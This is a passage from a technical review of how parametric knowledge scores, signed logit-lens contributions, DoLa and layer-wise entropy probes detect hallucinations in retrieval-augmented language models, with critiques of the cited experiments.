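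This is some of the better evidence that PKS responds to knowledge in the weights, because the score rose, as it should, when the researchers added information to the feed-forward layers. But the size of the increase doesn't show how much the model can recall. With the adapter alone, the Qwen model answered only about 55 of the 600 questions correctly, compared with 43 without it, so it evidently still couldn't recall most of the facts in the passages.

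The relation between PKS and accuracy also depends on which conditions are compared. Adding the adapter to a prompt with the document raised both. Replacing the document with the adapter also raised PKS, but accuracy fell from 64% to 9%. A high PKS can therefore occur with much better or much worse answers.

Part of the increase may be unrelated to the articles' content. Any adapter on the feed-forward layers changes their output, and the question-and-answer training also teaches the model a style of answering. In a separate test on questions that require several facts, the researchers trained one general adapter on a mixture of question-and-answer data. With the documents in the prompt, this adapter raised the smaller Qwen model's accuracy on one dataset from 28.3% to 47.3%, while document-specific adapters raised it to 40.0%. Measuring PKS with the general adapter, or with an adapter for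 the wrong article, would have shown how much of the increase was specific to the injected facts.

Adapters also tend to shorten answers. In one example, the model with the document in the prompt answered that a singer had fractured "her nose, as she fractured it and lost some teeth", while the model with the adapter just answered "her nose". If names and facts usually have higher PKS than connecting words, shorter answers will have a higher average PKS even if the layers process each fact the same way.

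Tang and colleagues also report that adapters made models more faithful to documents that contradict their earlier training. The researchers had put the document's content into the feed-forward layers, so the extra knowledge there supported the document. ReDeEP's remedy of turning these layers down could be counterproductive in such a system.

### Changing the prompt while keeping the question

Another way to control the comparison is to ask the same question with different information in the prompt. *Behavioral Probes for Information Flow in LLM Swarms*, which computes PKS only in the last tenth of layers, did this with questions about the families of public figures. The prompt contained irrelevant text, background on the person, a statement from which the answer followed, or the answer itself. In Qwen2.5-32B, PKS was lowest when the prompt contained enough information to answer, but the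 effect was fairly weak. ECS separated the conditions much more clearly.

PKS was higher when the prompt was unhelpful, as one would expect if it measured recall, but the choice of questions makes this reading doubtful. The researchers picked these family relations because the model was unlikely to have memorised them, so it had little to recall. The model may have used general knowledge to guess a plausible name, or the late layers may change the prediction more when the model is unsure.

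In a second experiment, the model had to name a species' genus as the prompt supplied its phylum, class, order and so on, one step at a time. PKS fell with each new piece of information and levelled off once later steps only repeated earlier information. Each new level also narrows the possible answers, so this result again fits PKS measuring either recall or uncertainty.

In a more realistic test, several steps searched the web and analysed files before a final step wrote the answer. Withholding the search results from the final step raised PKS by 0.214 on average (95% confidence interval 0.114 to 0.309). The researchers also caution that a low PKS doesn't show that an answer is correct, since the information in the prompt may be wrong. Sun and colleagues' plots suggest typical scores of a few millionths, so the two studies are very unlikely to be reporting PKS on the same scale, and a threshold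 from one would be meaningless in the other.

The table lists the direction of the association in each study, with ReDeEP for comparison:

| Study | Model | Layers used | Direction of the association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Llama-3-8B | 1 to 30 selected feed-forward layers | Higher PKS in hallucinated answers |
| Tan and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B | All 28, before feature selection | Higher PKS in hallucinated answers, mainly in later layers but apparently not the last |
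| *SEReDeEP* | Llama 3, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B | 2 to 15, all after the ninth | Larger change in predicted semantic entropy in hallucinated answers (shown for Llama 3) |
| Yeh and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B | All blocks except the last | Higher information processing rate in hallucinated answers |
| Dassen and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | All | Higher PFS in correct citations |
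| Dassen and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | The quarter most correlated with the labels | Higher PFS in correct citations |
| Tang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | All, with the increase mostly in late layers | Higher PKS with an adapter, and more correct answers than in the same condition without it |
| *Behavioral Probes for Information Flow in LLM Swarms* | Qwen2.5-32B | Last tenth | Lower PKS when the prompt contains enough information to answer |

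## Tracking the probability of one answer through each layer

PKS is the same whether a layer moves the prediction towards the document or away from it. A researcher who knows the competing answers can measure the direction by choosing one token, such as "Rome", and recording how its logit-lens probability changes across each attention layer and each feed-forward layer. This change is the layer's signed contribution to the token, which is positive if the token became more likely and negative if it became less likely.

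### The sum rule

Let $p_{\text{pre}}^{\,l}(t)$, $p_{\text{mid}}^{\,l}(t)$ and $p_{\text{post}}^{\,l}(t)$ be the lens's probabilities for token $t$ before block $l$, after its attention layer and after its feed-forward layer. The two contributions in that block are

$$a_l(t) = p_{\text{mid}}^{\,l}(t) - p_{\text{pre}}^{\,l}(t), \qquad f_l(t) = p_{\text{post}}^{\,l}(t) - p_{\text{mid}}^{\,l}(t)$$

The state after one block is also the state before the next. If we add up the contributions over all $L$ blocks, every intermediate probability therefore appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and only the two ends remain:

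$$\sum_{l=1}^{L} \big(a_l(t) + f_l(t)\big) = p_{\text{final}}(t) - p_{\text{initial}}(t)$$

Here is an invented example with two blocks, for a model whose document places the Colosseum in Madrid:

| Reading | Madrid | Change | Rome | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first block | 0.01 | | 0.02 | |
| After attention, block 1 | 0.50 | +0.49 | 0.04 | +0.02 |
| After feed-forward, block 1 | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.25 | +0.21 |
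| After attention, block 2 | 0.65 | +0.25 | 0.15 | −0.10 |
| After feed-forward, block 2 | 0.25 | −0.40 | 0.65 | +0.50 |
| Sum of changes | | +0.24 | | +0.63 |

The feed-forward layers raised the probability of "Rome" by a total of 0.71 and the attention layers lowered it by 0.08, for a net increase of 0.63.

Jensen-Shannon divergences don't add up like this, even when every layer moves the prediction in the same direction. In the earlier three-token example, one layer moved the prediction from (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) to (0.20, 0.70, 0.10) and scored 0.147. If two layers each make half of this move, passing through (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), each scores 0.038 and the total is 0.077. Rome's probability rises by 0.50 either way. A detector that adds up PKS over many layers, as ReDeEP does, would therefore give a lower score to an override that happens gradually.

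The sum rule also means that a signed measure could distinguish recall from copying only by how its total is divided between layers. The output token's probability usually starts near zero, so the layers' contributions add up to roughly its final probability whether the model recalled the token or copied it.

### How a contribution depends on everything else in the stream

A layer's signed contribution, like its PKS, depends on the prediction it receives from earlier layers, as well as on what it adds to the other tokens' logits. Suppose a layer raises Rome's logit by 2 and leaves the other logits alone. Rome's probability rises by 0.06 if it started at 0.01, by 0.38 if it started at 0.50, and by less than 0.01 if it started at 0.99. A layer can therefore get a large signed contribution mainly because earlier layers brought the answer's probability into the middle of the range, where the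 same change in logit changes the probability more.

Using log-probability instead of probability can change which layers look important. In *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Yu and Ananiadou (2023) scored individual entries of the feed-forward layers in Llama-7B, a 32-layer model from 2023, by how much each raised the correct answer's probability or log-probability. The top entries were all in layers 23 to 31 when scored by probability, and in layers 17 to 31 when scored by log-probability. When they set the ten highest-scoring entries to zero, the correct answer's average probability fell from 21.5% to 10.0% for the entries chosen by probability and to 9.2% for those chosen by log-probability, so log-probability was slightly better at identifying entries that affect the answer.

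Log-probability barely changes when the probability is already close to 1, even if the token's logit rises a lot. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out that going from 99% to 99.9999% takes an increase of 9.22 in the logit but changes the log-probability by only 0.01. They prefer log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which rise by exactly $c$ when a token's logit rises by $c$ and the others stay the same. The sum rule can't show which scale is best, because the intermediate readings cancel on all of them.

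Another option is to work with the logits themselves. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) writes a token's final logit as a sum of updates from the attention and feed-forward outputs, which is exact if the final normalisation is treated as a fixed rescaling. With two known answers, one can then subtract Madrid's logit from Rome's to remove anything a layer added equally to both. This still measures only the layer's direct effect on the logits, and the layer computed its update from the outputs of earlier layers.

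### Two stored facts about one person

Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, used signed contributions to study models that had learned two incompatible facts. They generated biographies of 2,000 fictional people and gave 1,000 of them a second biography that contradicted the first about a university or an employer. Niels Cavalli, for example, studied at the University of Ukopnwm in one biography and the University of Ohfgrgr in the other. They continued training existing models on both sets of biographies.

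The prompt was the text the two biographies share before they diverge. For Cavalli, it ends with "University of", and the next token is either "Uk" or "Oh". Pham and colleagues invented the names so that each began with a different token. They recorded both tokens' probabilities before each block, after its attention layer, and after its feed-forward layer. For comparison, they also recorded the average probability of the five most likely other tokens.

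In GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 48 blocks, the contributions to the two conflicting answers were largest from layer 21 to the end. Attention contributed more than the feed-forward layers throughout. We learn little from comparing these answers with the five alternatives, because if both conflicting answers end up more likely, the sum rule guarantees that their contributions add up to more, whatever mechanism produced them.

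Neither university appears in the prompt, so both answers had to come from the weights. Yet attention layers accounted for most of the increase in their probability. ReDeEP associates attention heads with the document and feed-forward layers with stored knowledge, but this result shows that a large attention contribution doesn't imply copying from the prompt.

It doesn't show that the attention layers stored the facts either. In the two-step account of recall, feed-forward layers would retrieve the university at Cavalli's name, and attention would carry it to the end of the prompt. Measuring contributions at the last token would then attribute the whole increase to attention, because it shows where an answer becomes visible in the prediction, which may be far from where the model retrieved it.

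Pham and colleagues then tested the attention layers with activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state with the corresponding part from another run. While the model processed the prompt about Cavalli, they replaced one attention layer's output with that layer's output from a run about another person. This person had only one biography, and their university was one of Cavalli's two. If the layer helps to determine the answer, the patch should raise the probability of that university.

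On average, patching layer 44 towards an answer shifted the model's preference slightly towards that answer. Before patching, the mean probability of the first answer minus that of the second was 0.017. Patching towards the first answer raised this to 0.073, and patching towards the second lowered it to −0.038. These opposite effects are good evidence that the layer carries information about the specific answer, since disruption alone would not shift the difference in both directions. But the mean absolute difference between the two probabilities was 0.27, so a shift of about 0.06 was usually too small to reverse the model's preference.

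Patching a single layer of GPT-2 XL made the chosen university the top prediction in only about 10% to 20% of cases, and the chosen employer in about 5% to 15%. The researchers also took the replacement from a copy of the model that they had trained without the contradictions. This avoided using another person's biography and raised the best result to 27%. In Qwen3-4B, patching succeeded in up to 70% of cases.

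They didn't run the corresponding test on the feed-forward layers because those layers made smaller contributions. This was a weak reason to exclude them, since a layer's contribution can be small at the last token even if the layer was essential at the name.

The signed measure distinguishes the two recalls, because a layer that raises the probability of "Uk" and lowers that of "Oh" gets opposite signs for the two tokens. But the experiment included no document that contradicted what the model recalls from its weights, so it doesn't test whether the measure can distinguish recall from copying.

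### Telling a model not to say a word

A different kind of conflict arises when the prompt forbids the most natural answer. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 blocks, 2,500 prompts to answer with one word each, then repeated each prompt with an instruction not to use the expected word. The prompts came in five groups of 500: facts ("The capital of France is"), idioms ("Spill the"), common sense ("A hammer is used to drive in"), creative completions, and deliberately strange sentences.

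With 16 sampled answers per prompt, the model used the forbidden word 9% of the time when the word's probability without the instruction was below 0.2, and 46% of the time when that probability was at least 0.8. Rana describes the relationship as a close fit to a logistic curve. But the violation rate was 20% to 21% in all three bins between 0.2 and 0.8, whereas the fitted curve gives about 31% at a starting probability of 0.7.

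Rana next applied the logit lens at the position just before the answer. Through layer 20 (counting from 0), the forbidden word's probability stayed below 0.0001 in both the failures, where the model went on to say the word, and the successes, where it did not. From layer 21, the probability rose steeply in the failures and much less in the successes. The averages in the last two rows of the table come from runs with the instruction.

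| | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Final probability of the word without the instruction | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Final probability of the word with the instruction | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| Attention contribution in the last block | −0.048 | −0.132 |
| Feed-forward contribution in the last block | +0.097 | +0.386 |

Attention often lowered the word's probability in the late layers, while feed-forward layers raised it in both groups. Rana concludes that the feed-forward layers outweigh this reduction when the model fails, since their contribution in the last block is about four times as large.

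The sum rule lets us check these figures. In the failures, the word's probability must have been about 0.41 before the last block, 0.27 after its attention layer and 0.66 at the end, which is possible. But in the successes, subtracting the feed-forward contribution of 0.097 from the final probability of 0.08 gives a probability of −0.017 after the attention layer, which is impossible. The figures in the January 2026 version of the paper must therefore come from different sets of prompts or from readouts that don't match. Rana's formula for the lens leaves out the final normalisation, which might explain the mismatch if it was also left out of the intermediate readings.

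Even taken at face value, the fourfold difference doesn't show that the feed-forward layer raised the word's log-odds more in the failures. Going from 0.27 to 0.66 is an increase of about 1.6 in log-odds. If the layer added the same amount in the successes and the word ended at 0.08, it would have started near 0.017 and gained only 0.063. Equal increases in log-odds would thus produce a sixfold difference in the signed contribution, more than Rana found. These are averages over many prompts, so the calculation is rough, but the difference could easily come from how likely the word already was before the last feed-forward layer.

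That layer may also raise the probability of whichever token is already most likely. One could test this by measuring the layer's contribution to the word the model outputs instead when it follows the instruction. If that contribution is about as large as the one to the forbidden word when the model fails, the layer probably makes the model more confident in general.

Rana also used activation patching on 769 prompts for which the forbidden word was very likely without the instruction. The patch replaced the residual stream in the run that had the instruction with the one from the run that didn't, one layer at a time. Patching any of layers 0 to 22 lowered the word's probability, mostly by 0.10 to 0.21. Patching layer 23 had almost no effect, and patching any of layers 24 to 27 raised the probability by 0.03 to 0.07.

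Rana takes this as causal confirmation that layers 23 to 27 drive the violations. But if the patch replaces the state at the answer position after the last block, the model must give the same output as it does without the instruction. The word then becomes more likely by exactly as much as the instruction had suppressed it, whichever layers were responsible. A positive effect at the end of the network is therefore expected and doesn't show that the late layers drive the violations. The patch also replaces everything in the residual stream at once, including what attention and all earlier layers wrote, so it can't confirm the separate claim about feed-forward layers.

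### Facts, phrases and the instruction itself

Rana's prompts also test more than facts. "Spill the beans" is a common phrase, and one of the strange sentences has "where" as its expected word, which is mostly a matter of grammar. A signed contribution can't distinguish these associations from recall of a fact any better than PKS can. Because Rana averages over the five groups, we can't tell how much of the contribution comes from facts.

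Attention could copy the forbidden word from the instruction, so the push toward that word might not come from a stored association with the question. Rana attributes 87.5% of the failures to this kind of priming and the other 12.5% to feed-forward layers overriding a suppression that was otherwise working.

But the evidence for this division is weak. Rana counts a failure as priming if the model attends more to the forbidden word than to "do not", or if the instruction made the word more likely. On the prompts where most failures occurred, the average share of attention in the failures was 0.205 for the forbidden word and 0.141 for "do not", compared with 0.200 and 0.142 in the successes. Most successes could well meet the first condition too. The figures in the paper's example of an override, where the forbidden word is "Real", the currency of Brazil, are also inconsistent. The instruction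 supposedly lowered the word's probability by 0.92, which would leave at most 0.08, but the paper gives a final probability of 0.82.

A better comparison keeps the instruction and changes which word it forbids. Wang and colleagues did this with Llama-2 chat models in 2023. Their prompts asked for a fact, such as the state the Golden Gate Bridge is in, and forbade either the correct answer, "California", or another word, such as "Florida". Forbidding the correct answer lowered its odds more than a thousandfold on average.

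They split the 7-billion-parameter model into 1,057 components: the initial embedding, 1,024 attention heads and 32 feed-forward layers. For each component, they took its output from the run that forbade "California", put it into the final sum of the other run, and measured the change in the log-odds of "California". Replacing the 35 most influential components this way reproduced the full suppression. Of these, 28 were attention heads and 7 were feed-forward layers, so feed-forward layers can also take part in suppressing a stored fact. This is compatible with Rana's finding that these layers push towards the forbidden word, because a layer may still push towards it, but less strongly, when the prompt forbids it.

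Wang and colleagues kept only prompts on which the instruction worked very well, so their result doesn't explain why the instruction sometimes fails. Their comparison also changes two things at once, since "California" appears in the prompt only when it is forbidden. A third version of the prompt that mentions the word and explicitly allows it would help separate the effect of mentioning it from the effect of forbidding it.

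An attention layer's total can also hide opposing effects from its individual heads. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) found that most heads in Llama 3 8B Instruct had almost no effect on a forbidden word, but a few raised or lowered its logit by up to 4. A negative total like Rana's −0.132 could therefore include heads that strongly promote the word.

### Choosing which answers to track

Using signed contributions on a real RAG system requires knowing which answers to compare. Pham and colleagues wrote both answers into the training data, and Rana chose prompts with one obvious completion. When a model summarises a long report, it is often unclear which alternative it might have recalled from its weights, or even which word in the summary to test. PKS does not require these choices, so a detector can compute it for every token of any answer.

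If we track only the token the model produced, the sum rule guarantees a large total for every confident answer, correct or not. We also can't tell whether the layer displaced the document's answer or just raised the probability of a word that had no strong competitor.

Researchers usually track only the first token of each answer, which cannot distinguish answers that start with the same token. Pham and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing names with unique first tokens. In the earlier example of the Chang'e-6 lunar samples, the document gives 1,935.3 grams and the stored figure is 1,731. Llama-2 splits numbers into single digits, so both answers begin with "1", and a layer that switches from one to the other may not change that token's probability at all. The researcher would have to supply the shared beginning and measure the first digit that differs. A single word can also have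 several tokens, since "Paris" with and without a preceding space are normally different tokens. Rana adds up many such variants when computing the word's overall probability but follows only the first token through the layers.

When the correct next token is known, the two kinds of measure can complement each other. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) tracks the log-probability of the target token alongside a symmetric KL divergence between neighbouring layers. In its new architecture, the target was more likely through much of the early and middle network, while the distribution as a whole changed more gradually. Judged by the divergence alone, this slower change could equally have meant that the model was making less progress towards the right token.

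## Divergence compared with entropy as a signal of hallucination

Like PKS, the entropy of each layer's prediction can be computed without choosing a token. Researchers used JSD to make models more accurate before they used it to look for hallucinations in RAG systems. They assumed that large changes in late layers bring in correct facts.

### DoLa and the late arrival of facts

Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, proposed a way to choose the next token by comparing the model's final prediction with an earlier one. It needs neither a document nor further training. For each new token, DoLa applies the unembedding matrix after several earlier blocks and selects the block whose prediction has the largest JSD from the final one. With $q_L$ for the final prediction and $q_M$ for the selected early one, the new score of token $t$ is

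$$\log q_L(t) - \log q_M(t)$$

Only tokens with at least a tenth of the leading token's final probability can compete. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, which makes each token's new probability proportional to $q_L(t)/q_M(t)$. Chuang and colleagues illustrate this with the capital of Washington State, which is Olympia, though a model may well prefer the better-known Seattle. With invented probabilities:

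| | Early layer | Final layer | Ratio | After DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Olympia | 0.05 | 0.40 | 8.00 | 0.87 |
| A third word | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

The model would normally answer "Seattle", but DoLa selects "Olympia" because its probability rose eightfold.

The idea that late changes to a prediction supply factual information came from observations of LLaMA-7B. When the model named the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize, its predictions for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986" were still changing in the last few layers. Its predictions for words like "was", and for words copied from the question, had settled by the middle layers. Chuang and colleagues checked this on news text with labelled names. The layer whose prediction differed most from the final one was layer 20 or later (of 32) for 59% of the tokens in names, but only 22% of other tokens.

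This evidence compares names with other words, not correct names with incorrect ones. A made-up laureate would also be a name, and the model's prediction might settle just as late. The comparison with the final layer also includes the combined effect of every attention and feed-forward layer in between, so it can't show which kind of layer changed the prediction.

The plotted values may also explain why typical PKS values look so small. Chuang and colleagues multiply their JSDs by $10^5$, as Sun and colleagues do in one of their plots. If both groups averaged over the 32,000 vocabulary entries instead of summing, the maximum JSD would be about 0.00002, not 0.693. With summing, Sun and colleagues' scores would be roughly 0.05 to 0.11, which is much more plausible for a layer that noticeably changes the prediction.

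DoLa raised the original LLaMA models' share of truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA by 12 to 17 percentage points across four model sizes. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite plausible but false answers. On GPT-2 Medium, however, DoLa lowered accuracy on a test of factual news completions from 41.0% to 22.2%. Chuang and colleagues suspect that small models have learned too few facts for the differences between their layers to be useful.

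With LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, a fixed layer near the end did better than a layer selected by JSD on all three of TruthfulQA's multiple-choice scores. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) selected layers by their attention patterns instead of by JSD, and its accuracy with LLaMA-7B was almost the same as DoLa's (34.1% against 34.6%).

The gains mostly disappeared on other models. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested ten models in *Steering off Course* and reported the best of several settings for each. On TruthfulQA, only the original Llama and Pythia clearly improved. Llama 3 stayed the same at both sizes, and one score for the largest Qwen 2 model fell from 0.63 to 0.46. They also found that the original paper had skipped the final softmax on the multiple-choice questions, and skipping it can favour answers because of their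 length. By Chuang and colleagues' own figures, including the softmax halves the largest gain for LLaMA-7B, from 23.2 to 11.6 points.

Da Silva and colleagues suggest a reason for the failures. In their layer-by-layer plots, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers start to rise at the same layer, so an earlier layer gives little indication of whether the model is about to favour the correct one. *PruneCD* (2025) adds that DoLa often selects the earliest layer it is allowed to use, whose prediction contains little information to contrast with.

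### The same late change with and without a document

Sun and colleagues cite DoLa to support their finding that late feed-forward layers change the prediction more in hallucinated answers. But DoLa amplifies whatever the late layers add, while their own method, AARF, turns down the late feed-forward layers when it detects a likely hallucination.

Both can be right, because a document changes what the late layers can add. Without a document, the correct answer has to come from the weights, so a late change has a fair chance of moving the prediction towards it. With an accurate document, attention may already have ranked the correct answer first, and stored knowledge can then only support that answer or favour a different one.

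Suppose the document places the Colosseum in Madrid. An early layer gives Madrid 0.70, Rome 0.20 and a third word 0.10, and the final layer gives 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10. The model would correctly follow the document and answer "Madrid". From these two layers, DoLa would compute 0.22, 0.49 and 0.28 and answer "Rome". If the question came without a document, the same shift towards Rome would be an improvement. This example is only a calculation. Chuang and colleagues did not test DoLa with retrieved documents, and they list this among its limitations.

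DoLa's observations also make it more plausible that PKS partly depends on how many names and dates an answer contains, whether or not they are correct. Comparing PKS for correct and incorrect names in the same positions would help test this.

Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *SAKED*, treat large changes in prediction between layers as a warning of hallucination in models that describe images, where the image plays much the same role as the document. Their stability score for a layer is 1 minus the JSD between its prediction and the previous layer's. Their motivating example is a LLaVA-1.5 caption that mentions people who aren't in the picture, where the JSD rises sharply around layer 28. SAKED combines this score with two measures of visual attention, then contrasts the most stable layer with the least stable one. Across five models, it reduced the share of mentioned objects that were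 hallucinated from 11.0% to 9.7%, while DoLa raised it to 16.1%. Removing the JSD term raised the average over four models from 10.0% to 11.4%, but about two thirds of that increase came from InstructBLIP, and Qwen2.5-VL did no worse. Like DoLa's comparison, the score doesn't separate the effects of attention from those of feed-forward layers.

### What entropy measures

The entropy of a prediction $p$ is

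$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

It is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when every token is equally likely, which for a vocabulary of 128,000 gives about 11.8. JSD compares two predictions, while entropy describes how spread out a single prediction is. The difference is clear in three of the cases from the earlier three-token example:

| What the layer does | JSD | Entropy before | Entropy after |
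|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides the document with the stored answer | 0.147 | 0.802 | 0.802 |
| Sharpens the prediction without changing the ranking | 0.150 | 1.080 | 0.386 |
| Adds to a stored answer that already leads | 0.007 | 0.394 | 0.196 |

JSD barely distinguishes the override from the sharpening, but entropy separates them easily. The override doesn't change the entropy, because the two leading answers swap probabilities. A detector that used only entropy, like *SEReDeEP*'s score, could therefore miss an override unless entropy also rose at some point.

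It isn't obvious in advance whether high or low entropy should count against a layer. *Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models* (2024) presents a variant of DoLa that contrasts the lowest-entropy layer for open-ended prompts and the highest-entropy layer for all others.

### Three entropies at every layer

*TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) leaves this choice to a trained classifier. In every block, it applies the logit lens to the attention layer's output, the feed-forward layer's output, and the residual stream after both, and keeps only the entropy of each resulting distribution. A 32-layer model thus gives 96 numbers, far fewer than the thousands of entries in a single internal state.

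The experiments tested three instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, on four benchmarks. HaluEval, SQuAD2.0 and HotpotQA supply a passage with each question, while TriviaQA was used without one. Each benchmark contributed 10,000 examples, half labelled correct and half hallucinated, and 80% of the examples were used for training. The main classifier, or probe, was a small neural network with three hidden layers.

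TriLens had an AUROC of 0.810 to 0.943 across 12 combinations of model and benchmark. It beat ICR Probe, the strongest earlier detector that the researchers tested, in all 12, by 0.121 on average. It had the best result of any method tested in 11 of the 12. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, where a probe on the full internal states reached 0.830 and TriLens reached 0.810.

Each of the three entropies helped detect hallucinations. Adding attention entropy to residual-stream entropy helped more than adding feed-forward entropy in eight of the nine combinations with a passage, while feed-forward entropy helped more in two of the three without a passage. This fits the idea that feed-forward layers matter more when a model has to rely on recall. However, the differences are often under 0.01, and Yang and colleagues attribute them mainly to the models' architecture.

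### Does entropy beat divergence?

To compare divergence with entropy directly, Yang and colleagues computed the JSD between each layer's prediction and the final one, as DoLa does, and trained the same kind of classifier on these values. The results almost exactly match those reported elsewhere in the paper for Llama-3-8B, so they apparently cover only this model. The middle column of the table comes from the paper's ablation and uses only the residual stream's entropy.

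| Benchmark | JSD from the final layer | Entropy of the residual stream | All three entropies | Three entropies and JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.762 | 0.871 | 0.914 | 0.916 |
| SQuAD2.0 | 0.854 | 0.898 | 0.916 | 0.917 |
| HotpotQA | 0.893 | 0.912 | 0.943 | 0.942 |
| TriviaQA | 0.868 | 0.854 | 0.886 | 0.886 |

The three entropies together predict hallucination better than JSD on every benchmark, and adding the JSD values to them barely changes the results. But the entropies supply three times as many inputs, some of them computed from the attention and feed-forward outputs, which the JSD features don't use. Comparing JSD with the residual stream's entropy alone is fairer, because both use the same 32 states. That entropy is the better predictor on the three benchmarks that include a passage, but slightly worse than JSD on TriviaQA, the only one where the model must answer from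 its weights.

Even this comparison is somewhat uncertain, because a separate control in the appendix gives much lower figures for the same entropies, for example 0.764 instead of 0.871 for the residual stream on HaluEval. With the lower figures, JSD would outperform entropy on three of the four benchmarks.

The gap is widest on HaluEval. Yang and colleagues explain that the intermediate layers had already converged on the final prediction there. The JSD was therefore close to zero for both correct and hallucinated answers. Entropy can still differ between them, because the layers can converge early on an uncertain prediction as well as a confident one.

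Some of entropy's advantage may come from the final layer rather than the intermediate ones. The entropy features include the final layer's entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty about its next token, while the JSD features leave it out. On TriviaQA, this final entropy alone gave Llama-3-8B an AUROC of 0.834, and adding the other 31 layers raised it by only 0.020. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) reports good detection across ten models using only the average and maximum of output entropies.

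The result also seems to depend a lot on where in the answer one takes the reading. In the TriLens experiments, output entropy averaged over the scored text reached only 0.593 for the same model and benchmark. The paper mentions "a fixed readout rule" but doesn't specify the position. If it used the last token of the answer, the final entropy would measure uncertainty about what follows the answer, not about the answer itself.

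### Why this doesn't settle the value of PKS

TriLens also tested a divergence within each layer, the JSD between the readings of the attention output and the feed-forward output. Adding it to the three entropies raised the AUROC by 0.001 on average and by at most 0.006. This is not direct evidence against PKS, which compares the residual stream before and after the feed-forward layer. Attention and feed-forward outputs can favour quite different tokens without changing the combined prediction much, for example if both are small compared with what the stream already contains.

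The paper's closest test to PKS uses the entropy of the state just before the feed-forward layer as well as the entropy after it. This raised the average AUROC from 0.814 to 0.833 with logistic regression, and from 0.817 to 0.827 with the neural network. But the layer can override a prediction without changing the entropy, so this small gain doesn't imply that the JSD between the same two states would also add little.

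Reading an isolated output as a prediction is questionable. Because of the final normalisation, an output that barely affects the residual stream gets the same entropy as one a hundred times longer in the same direction. A layer can also act mainly by suppressing a token. If its output lowered the logit of "Rome" and left all the others alone, the entropy would be close to the maximum, although the layer might have determined the answer. The entropy of an isolated output also does not show the effect of entropy neurons, which adjust the model's overall confidence. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these readings are not real next-token predictions and defend them only as useful features.

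Another problem is that these tests may not show how well the signal detects a model's own mistakes. The researchers ran each finished answer through the model in a single forced pass, instead of recording the model's states as it wrote. For HaluEval and SQuAD2.0, they used the labels that came with the dataset. Their explanation is that uncertainty rises when the model recalls the true answer but the text it is given contains a different one. That is a good way to detect someone else's mistake, but a model that makes the mistake itself has presumably found the wrong answer likely enough to write.

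### The best layer depends on the benchmark

Yang and colleagues also looked for the single layer whose residual-stream entropy best separated correct from hallucinated answers. The table gives its number, counting from 0:

| Model | Last layer | HaluEval | SQuAD2.0 | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27 | 21 | 4 | 27 | 27 |
| Llama-3-8B | 31 | 10 | 11 | 31 | 31 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 41 | 1 | 2 | 40 | 40 |

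The results suggest that errors can be detected in earlier layers when the question comes with a passage. HotpotQA doesn't fit this pattern well, since its best layer is at or near the end in all three models. A detector that reads only late layers would miss some of the signal on HaluEval and SQuAD2.0.

The results for Gemma are hard to interpret as recall. Layer 1 alone reached an AUROC of 0.699 on HaluEval, and layer 2 reached 0.749 on SQuAD2.0. In these early layers, the model has barely begun to process the question and the logit lens is least reliable. Entropy at this depth may mostly reflect which words the text contains, so the classifier could be detecting differences in how the two kinds of examples are written. Training the classifier on one benchmark and testing it on another still gave an average AUROC of 0.848, so what it detects isn't specific to one dataset.

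### Errors that the model makes with confidence

Entropy should work worst when a model is sure of a wrong answer, and such answers are more common after instruction tuning. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five base models and their instruction-tuned versions up to 22,267 factual questions without giving them documents. Wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95 were 10 to 35 times as common in the tuned versions. For Mistral-7B, they rose from 97 to 1,366.

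Huang and colleagues then applied the logit lens to confident answers, both correct and incorrect. In both groups, the top token usually settled only in the last 15% of the network, and the two groups followed nearly the same path before that. They conclude that confident errors can't be detected early. But selecting answers by their final confidence makes the groups similar at the end by design, and a classifier using many layers might still tell them apart even if their averages overlap.

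Semantic entropy, which measures disagreement in meaning between sampled answers, also stopped being useful in tuned models. Its AUROC for separating correct from incorrect answers fell from 0.78 in base models to 0.51 in tuned ones, because the tuned models often repeated the same wrong name. Huang and colleagues tried five remedies without retraining, including DoLa and a threshold on entropy. None removed more than about 8% of the confident errors while keeping at least 97% of the correct answers.

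## What the projection onto the vocabulary leaves out

PKS, signed contributions and layer-by-layer entropy all rely on the logit lens, which treats an intermediate state as if it were the final one. This can mislead for three reasons. Early states may use different coordinates from the final state. Normalisation makes a layer's apparent effect depend on the norm of the vector already in the residual stream. Some directions in the stream barely affect the logits.

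### Reading early layers with a tuned lens

The logit lens leaves out everything the remaining layers add. Those layers may add nearly the same vector for every prompt, and a reading taken without that vector can be nonsense because the unembedding matrix normally receives states that include it. Different layers can also represent the same information with different directions. In Pythia 12B, a 2023 model, two entries of the residual stream start to vary far more than the others at layer 4. Even without those two entries, the statistics of the states change steadily from layer to layer.

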